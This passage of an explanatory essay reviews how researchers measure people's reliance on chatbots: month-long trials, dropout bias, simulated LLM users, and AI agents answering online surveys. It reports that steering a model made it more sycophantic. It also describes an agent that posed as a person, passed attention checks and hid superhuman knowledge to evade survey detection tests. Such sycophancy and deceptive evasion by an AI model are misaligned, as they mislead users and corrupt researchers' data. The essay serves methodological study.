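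The 2,028 participants were randomly assigned a setting and talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half, chosen at random, discussed emotional topics, and the rest discussed UK politics. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the model was (liking). Once a week, they rated statements such as "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" (wanting). The table compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two formal ones.

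| Rating out of 100 | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap didn't change significantly |
| Feels understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Sad that conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Expects to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

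Kirk and colleagues conclude that liking and wanting diverged, but the changes in liking were small. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month. The gap between these ratings and those of the formal models shrank, and about half of that change came from people liking the formal models more.

The evidence on wanting has a different weakness. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Being sad that conversations "are finished this week" meant something different on the last Friday than on the first, so the rise may show that people minded the ending rather than that they had grown steadily more attached.

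As a behavioural measure, the researchers also let participants choose at the end between stopping and spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group who had talked to the model only once, which implies a rate of roughly 28% in that group. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one session or a month. On average, relationship-seeking models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than formal ones, and some people may have said goodbye out of politeness. A better test of wanting would be to give everyone free access after the study and count who comes back without being paid.

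Kirk and colleagues classified each participant by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, which they call a signal of dependency. This classification uses only the direction of change, so it includes someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while his sadness rose from 10 to 12. Comparing groups is more informative. The pattern was about 9 percentage points more common (one extra case for every 11 people) among those who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model than among those who discussed politics with a formal one.

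Steering the model also made it more sycophantic, so flattery may explain part of the apparent effect of relationship-seeking. Liking and attachment both peaked at the moderate setting (λ = 0.5), so an experiment that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would have missed the strongest effect.

Using relationship-seeking models for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional health. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. People who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse (0.06 standard deviations) emotional health than those who discussed politics.

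### What a no-chatbot group adds

Like the ChatGPT trial, Kirk and colleagues' main experiment had no group without a chatbot. If loneliness falls over a month in such a study, the chatbot may have helped, or the cause may be something else, such as the arrival of spring. People who join a study at a bad time also tend to feel better later, whatever they do.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The word games controlled for the effects of taking part in a study and spending ten minutes a day at a screen. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. But with about 90 people per group, a simple comparison of final scores has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only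 if it is about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, so the study could easily have missed a smaller effect.

People who saw the chatbot as more human-like said it affected their relationships more. The researchers suggest that seeing it this way causes the effect, but they didn't randomly assign people to see it as more or less human-like.

The right comparison depends on the question. Comparing a chatbot with word games shows what the chatbot adds beyond a daily pastime. To find out whether the man on warfarin would be better off phoning someone, researchers would have to compare the chatbot with a phone call.

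### People who leave and models that change

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people but analysed only 981 (39%). Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of those who had at least one conversation, and dropout didn't differ between versions of the model. They paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week.

Dropout is most harmful when the chatbot affects who leaves. Suppose 100 people use a formal chatbot that has no effect on loneliness. During the month, 50 of them become lonelier by 4 points and 50 less lonely by 4 points, for unrelated reasons. If 30 of those who became lonelier find the chatbot cold and quit, the average change among the remaining 70 is

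(20 × 4 − 50 × 4) ÷ 70 = −1.7 points

The formal chatbot now seems to reduce loneliness. Comparing the initial loneliness of participants who quit with that of those who stayed wouldn't reveal the problem, because the two groups could have started out equally lonely.

Exclusions can have a similar effect even in a five-minute study. Shi and colleagues dropped conversations in which either side sent fewer than three messages. After this and other exclusions, they analysed about 89% of the people assigned to confide in an AI but only about 78% of those assigned to a human. If the excluded human partners were mostly ones who barely replied, the results make the human conversations look better than they were.

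Losing participants also makes small effects harder to detect. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to exercise, 18 participants didn't finish, and the apparent benefits of an empathetic version weren't statistically significant. The best remedy is to keep collecting data from people who stop using the chatbot, since they can still fill in the final questionnaire. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* repeats its analysis with people who hadn't completed all seven days.

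The chatbot can change during a study too. Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT, which OpenAI can update at any time. If an update in the third week made it friendlier, every group would get it, so comparisons between groups would still be fair. But a rise in dependence after the second week could come from the update rather than longer use. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose files anyone can download and keep unchanged. However, it was much weaker than the chatbots most people use.

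Usage logs come from the chatbots people already use. MIT Media Lab describes these logs as a record of natural behaviour that complements controlled studies, but researchers can't tell from them why someone keeps coming back.

### Who decides how much is too much

Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment on one occasion, from overdependence, a pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment, learning and autonomy. They extend this to emotional support, where people may form "inappropriate attachments" that displace human contact, though researchers still have to decide which attachments are inappropriate.

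Kirk and colleagues don't treat attachment as harmful in itself, noting that excitement also fades as attachment deepens in a good marriage. They worry about chatbots because people felt less understood over time and their well-being didn't improve. That standard is reasonable but strict, since many people would miss a nightly radio programme even if it had never raised their score on a well-being questionnaire.

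Questionnaires on dependence don't settle whether a person's reliance is a problem, because whoever writes the statements decides what counts as one. Missing a chatbot when it is unavailable could be a symptom of dependence or an ordinary reaction to losing company. Whether reliance is a problem also depends on what the person would do instead. Someone who talks to the chatbot instead of ringing his sister may be losing something, but if he has nobody to ring, he may lose nothing from the same hours of use.

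Researchers could let users decide how much reliance is too much, but using a chatbot can change what users want. In experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more inclined to seek one out later. A man who says after a month that he is happy to confide only in a chatbot might have been alarmed by the idea at the start. Researchers could therefore ask people beforehand what they would consider too much, such as cancelling plans to talk to the chatbot or being unable to stop when they want to. At the end, they could ask how often these things had happened and whether people still minded. If the behaviour has become more common and people have stopped minding, researchers should report both changes, because anyone who saw only the final answers would think people were content.

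## Replacing human participants with simulated users

Trials that follow hundreds or thousands of people for a month are slow and expensive, so some researchers instruct language models to play the participants, which produces thousands of answers in an afternoon. Researchers can test whether these simulated users rely on chatbots as people do by repeating an experiment that people have already completed, with models in their place.

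### Relying on an answer before seeing it

In *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game with an AI agent. They saw a question, such as what the capital of Estonia is, and only the first words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". They then chose either to rely on the hidden answer or to look it up later. Relying on the agent earned points if its answer was right and lost points if it was wrong, while looking it up scored zero. The points didn't affect anyone's pay, so players had little at risk.

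Players couldn't check an answer they hadn't seen, so they had to go by the wording and the context. The researchers took phrases that nine language models often used and sorted them into strong ("I'm certain it's"), moderate ("I believe it's") and weak ("It could be"). They then calculated how often people relied on each kind of phrase in each context.

Each of the three experiments had 50 participants. In one, five agents each answered questions on a single subject. Participants relied on 90% of strongly worded answers and 15% of weakly worded ones in college mathematics, compared with 83% and 7% in law. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people see machines as good at calculation. But the mathematics agent answered only mathematics questions, so participants may have reacted to the questions rather than the agent's specialty.

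In another experiment, one agent was usually confident and the other usually hesitant. People relied on the same moderate phrases about 5 percentage points less often when the confident agent used them, although they rated that agent as more competent (3.35 out of 5, compared with 2.45). They seem to have judged each phrase against the agent's usual way of talking. So people who think a chatbot is more competent overall don't always rely more on a particular answer it gives.

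The third experiment added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!", which raised reliance by only 1.7% on average. The abstract also mentions 30% more reliance on agents that people saw as more competent, but that figure compares people who gave different ratings, so it isn't an effect of the greeting.

### Repeating the game with language models

In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) repeated the experiment on subject areas. They had the 90 questions and the 15 published reliance rates, one for each combination of five subject areas and three strengths of wording. They didn't have individual players' choices. They also didn't know which phrase went with which question, so they made new pairings.

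Wang and Hu asked four small models to reply "RELY" or "LOOK_UP", going through the questions 48 times. In a second round, they also described the user the model should play, such as someone who often checks answers. They asked four models, three of them larger, to choose between the letters A and B, and recorded the probability of each letter. Models can favour one letter whatever it stands for, so Wang and Hu swapped the letters and averaged the results.

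The table shows some of the reliance rates. Phi 3.5 mini is one of the small models, and the other two are from the second group.

| Subject and wording | People | Phi 3.5 mini | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, strong | 90% | 95% | 43% | 55% |
| Mathematics, moderate | 59% | 95% | 35% | 49% |
| Mathematics, weak | 15% | 83% | 14% | 1% |
| Law, strong | 83% | 86% | 33% | 2% |
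| Law, moderate | 50% | 88% | 24% | 0% |
| Law, weak | 7% | 69% | 7% | 0% |

Most of the models relied more on strongly worded answers than on weakly worded ones, as people did. Averaged across the five subjects, the gap was 77 points for people and 32 for Mistral Small. Qwen 72B and people both relied more on answers about mathematics than on answers about law, but when the wording was strong, the difference was 53 points for Qwen 72B and 7 for people.

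Wang and Hu scored agreement in several ways. The simplest score is the average distance between the models' 15 rates and the human ones. For another score, they calculated the gap in rates between every pair of subjects at each strength of wording, then measured how far the model's gap was from the human one.

| Simulated user | Error in rates (points) | Error in differences between subjects (points) |
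|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 50.1 | 4.6 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 37.8 | 10.3 |
| Phi 3.5 mini with user descriptions | 20.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 30.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small | 22.5 | 8.3 |
| Expected if people repeated the study | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The real differences between subjects are small, so predicting no difference gives an error of only 4.6 points, and no model did better. Qwen 0.5B, the smallest model, has the best score for differences because it looked up every answer and so showed no difference between subjects. Describing the user to Phi brought its rates closer to the human ones but moved its differences further away, so a researcher who checked only the rates would have chosen the wrong prompt.

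A model can also match the direction of human differences for the wrong reason. Only eight of the 30 differences were clear enough to count, and Qwen 7B matched seven of them. But all eight compare mathematics or algebra with philosophy, religion or law, so any model that favours mathematical subjects will do well. If you shuffled the five subject names at random, one in ten arrangements would match at least seven.

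Wang and Hu tested only small or fairly old models, none of them frontier models, and the human rates come from just 50 people. The results are good evidence against using the tested models in place of people, but they don't show that newer models would fail.

### What a matching average can hide

Even simulated users with the right average can behave quite differently from people. Suppose a chatbot gives equal numbers of right and wrong answers about drug interactions, and both groups accept 60% of them:

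| Share of answers accepted | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 60% | 60% |
| Most trusting half / most wary half | 90% / 30% | 60% / 60% |
| Right answers / wrong answers | 65% / 55% | 90% / 30% |

The average does not show that some people accept almost everything. It also does not show that people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, while the simulated users do this well. Someone who studied only the simulated users would think over-reliance was a much smaller problem than it is.

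Something like the last row happens with current models. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had expressed. A model wrote the user's next message, which Huang compared with the real one. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back after 27.1% of each. Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its average rate of pushback closer to the human average, but it still pushed back equally often after challenges and endorsements.

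Luna's reactions depended more on whether the chatbot was right than real users' reactions did. When the chatbot endorsed a false opinion, Luna objected 58% of the time and real users 12%, even though Luna was supposed to hold that opinion. Another language model judged which opinions were false, and Huang hadn't planned this analysis in advance. But the result suggests a serious problem for research on over-reliance. A model playing the man on warfarin might reject bad advice about ibuprofen because the model was trained on pharmacology that he never learned.

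Results from one model don't necessarily apply to another. Claude Opus 5.5's responses to challenges and endorsements differed about as much as people's did, but it pushed back twice as often as people. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' success rates with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones.

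Differences between people are hard to reproduce too. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries compare four chatbots, then had GPT-4o play each person. The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots but predicted each person's preferences poorly. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

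### Simulated experiments

Experimenters usually care less about people's answers than about how a change in the chatbot affects those answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) compared simulations with an experiment that tested climate messages on 59,508 people. Three small, older models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Choosing the prompt that best predicted individual answers made the effect estimates less accurate in eight of nine comparisons.

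The simulated people also acted more in line with their attitudes. Belief in climate change and action on it correlated at 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulation. If the same happens in studies of chatbot use, simulated users will make trust and reliance look more closely linked than they are among real users.

Another problem is that a simulated user's background can change depending on which chatbot is being tested (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026, *The Illusion of Intervention*). Real participants have the same background whichever chatbot they get, but a language model fills in missing details about its character from the conversation. If the prompt mentions only a 30-year-old man, he may become a serious athlete when a fitness chatbot uses technical language and an inactive person when it doesn't. The comparison is then unfair because the two chatbots have different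 users.

Lin and colleagues detect this drift by asking simulated users about traits that the chatbot couldn't have changed. They measure it with the total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |share with chatbot A − share with chatbot B|

Suppose 60% of simulated users say they have a degree after talking to chatbot A, and 40% do after talking to chatbot B. The total variation distance between the two groups is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. It would be 0 if the groups were the same, though small samples produce some distance by chance. Specifying relevant traits in the prompt can reduce this difference, but adding less relevant ones sometimes increases it.

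### Panels, students and professionals

Researchers who use real people still have to choose whom to recruit. Students are cheap to recruit and can be supervised in person, but they are young and similar to each other, like those in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments. Paid online panels provide a wider range of adults within hours. Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, but they are the right choice for studying chatbots at work.

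These groups may also rely on chatbots for different reasons. A pharmacist who asks about warfarin and ibuprofen already knows the answer or can easily judge it, so she probably uses the chatbot to save time. A patient may have to take the answer on trust. To study people like the man on warfarin, researchers should recruit patients who take the drug, and verify this where they can, because paid respondents may lie about their medication to qualify for a study.

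### Participants who use AI

Online participants may also get a chatbot to answer for them. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys while posing as a person of a given age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, typed with plausible mistakes and usually declined tasks that would have revealed superhuman knowledge. It could often guess what an experiment was about, so such agents could produce a demand effect even without human participants.

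Westwood showed that this was possible but not how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that an agent would also need a credible account and have to evade a platform's checks over many surveys. One of these researchers works for the recruitment company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured AI-agent responses on seven platforms. They used five tests, including checks of typing patterns and invisible instructions that only software would read. They also gave the tests to 211 people in person to see how often humans fail.

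| Source of participants | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 41.0% |

Some of those who failed were probably people who pasted or looked up answers. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged about 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and under 1% from 12 other companies. Sophisticated agents could escape both studies' tests. When Zhang and colleagues had a person help one commercial agent, it passed all five tests in about a third of its runs. The only agent they never detected had been built with full knowledge of the tests. It cost $6.23 per survey to earn $1, so it wouldn't be worth running.

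People who get help from AI are harder to detect. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample admitted using AI for such questions, but none of the Prolific participants in *A Penny for Your Prompts* did.

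This can especially bias research on trust in AI. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents who failed the tests considered it much more ethical to use AI to complete surveys than the other respondents did (2.47 compared with 1.04). They might well report more trust in AI too.

Measures of reliance can shift in the other direction. Suppose participants reject 40% of a chatbot's wrong answers on their own, but a fifth of them secretly consult a better chatbot and reject 95%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 95% = 51%, so participants seem better at resisting bad advice than they are. If a warning helps only the participants who don't cheat, its average effect shrinks by a fifth, and detecting it takes about 56% more participants (1 ÷ 0.8² ≈ 1.56).

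Researchers can block pasting, ask for spoken answers or supervise participants by video. But people who use chatbots at home can paste a reply into a search engine or ask a second chatbot. A study that prevents this may keep its data clean but also stop the checking it was meant to measure. Recording outside searches, as Yazan and colleagues did with their browser extension, avoids that problem but puts many people off taking part.

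### What simulated users are good for

Simulated users are most useful before a study begins. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes using simulations to find confusing instructions and choose promising designs, then testing those designs on people. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* likewise suggests using simulated respondents to screen questionnaire statements before a pilot.

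Wang and Hu showed their models each question with all five agents, so a law agent might answer a mathematics question. With strong wording, Mistral Small relied 13 points more on agents whose specialty matched the question. We don't know whether humans would do the same, but the design would be easy to run with people and would show whether Zhou and colleagues' participants reacted to the agent or to the question.

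Using simulations to decide which effects are real is riskier. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that weren't significant in people. If a single model had both rates, researchers could infer almost nothing from a significant result about whether people show the effect.

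Researchers can correct simulated results with some human data. In the simplest version, they simulate a large group as well as a "twin" of each real participant:

corrected average = simulated average + (real participants' average − their twins' average)

If 2,000 simulated users follow 66% of the advice, and 200 real people follow 50% while their simulated twins follow 64%, the simulation overshoots by 14 points and the corrected figure is 66 − 14 = 52%. This estimate is more precise than one from the 200 people alone only if the twins predict fairly well who follows more advice and who follows less. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't.

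### Why simulations can't explain trust

Simulated users are not good evidence of why people trust chatbots. A researcher could tell a model to play a man with a sore back who can't reach a pharmacist, then ask why he relied on the chatbot. If the model's answer is that he couldn't reach a pharmacist, it is repeating the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention pharmacists, the model may still produce a plausible reason, but that doesn't show how many real patients rely on chatbots for that reason.

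Simulated users also can't replace people in experiments that change the situation instead of asking for reasons. Giving real patients a free phone line to a pharmacist would show whether they had relied on the chatbot for lack of an alternative. A simulated patient has no pain, doesn't have to wait on hold and can't be harmed by a wrong answer. If it stops using the chatbot when the prompt mentions the phone line, the researcher has only a prediction of what patients would do, and still has to check it with real patients.
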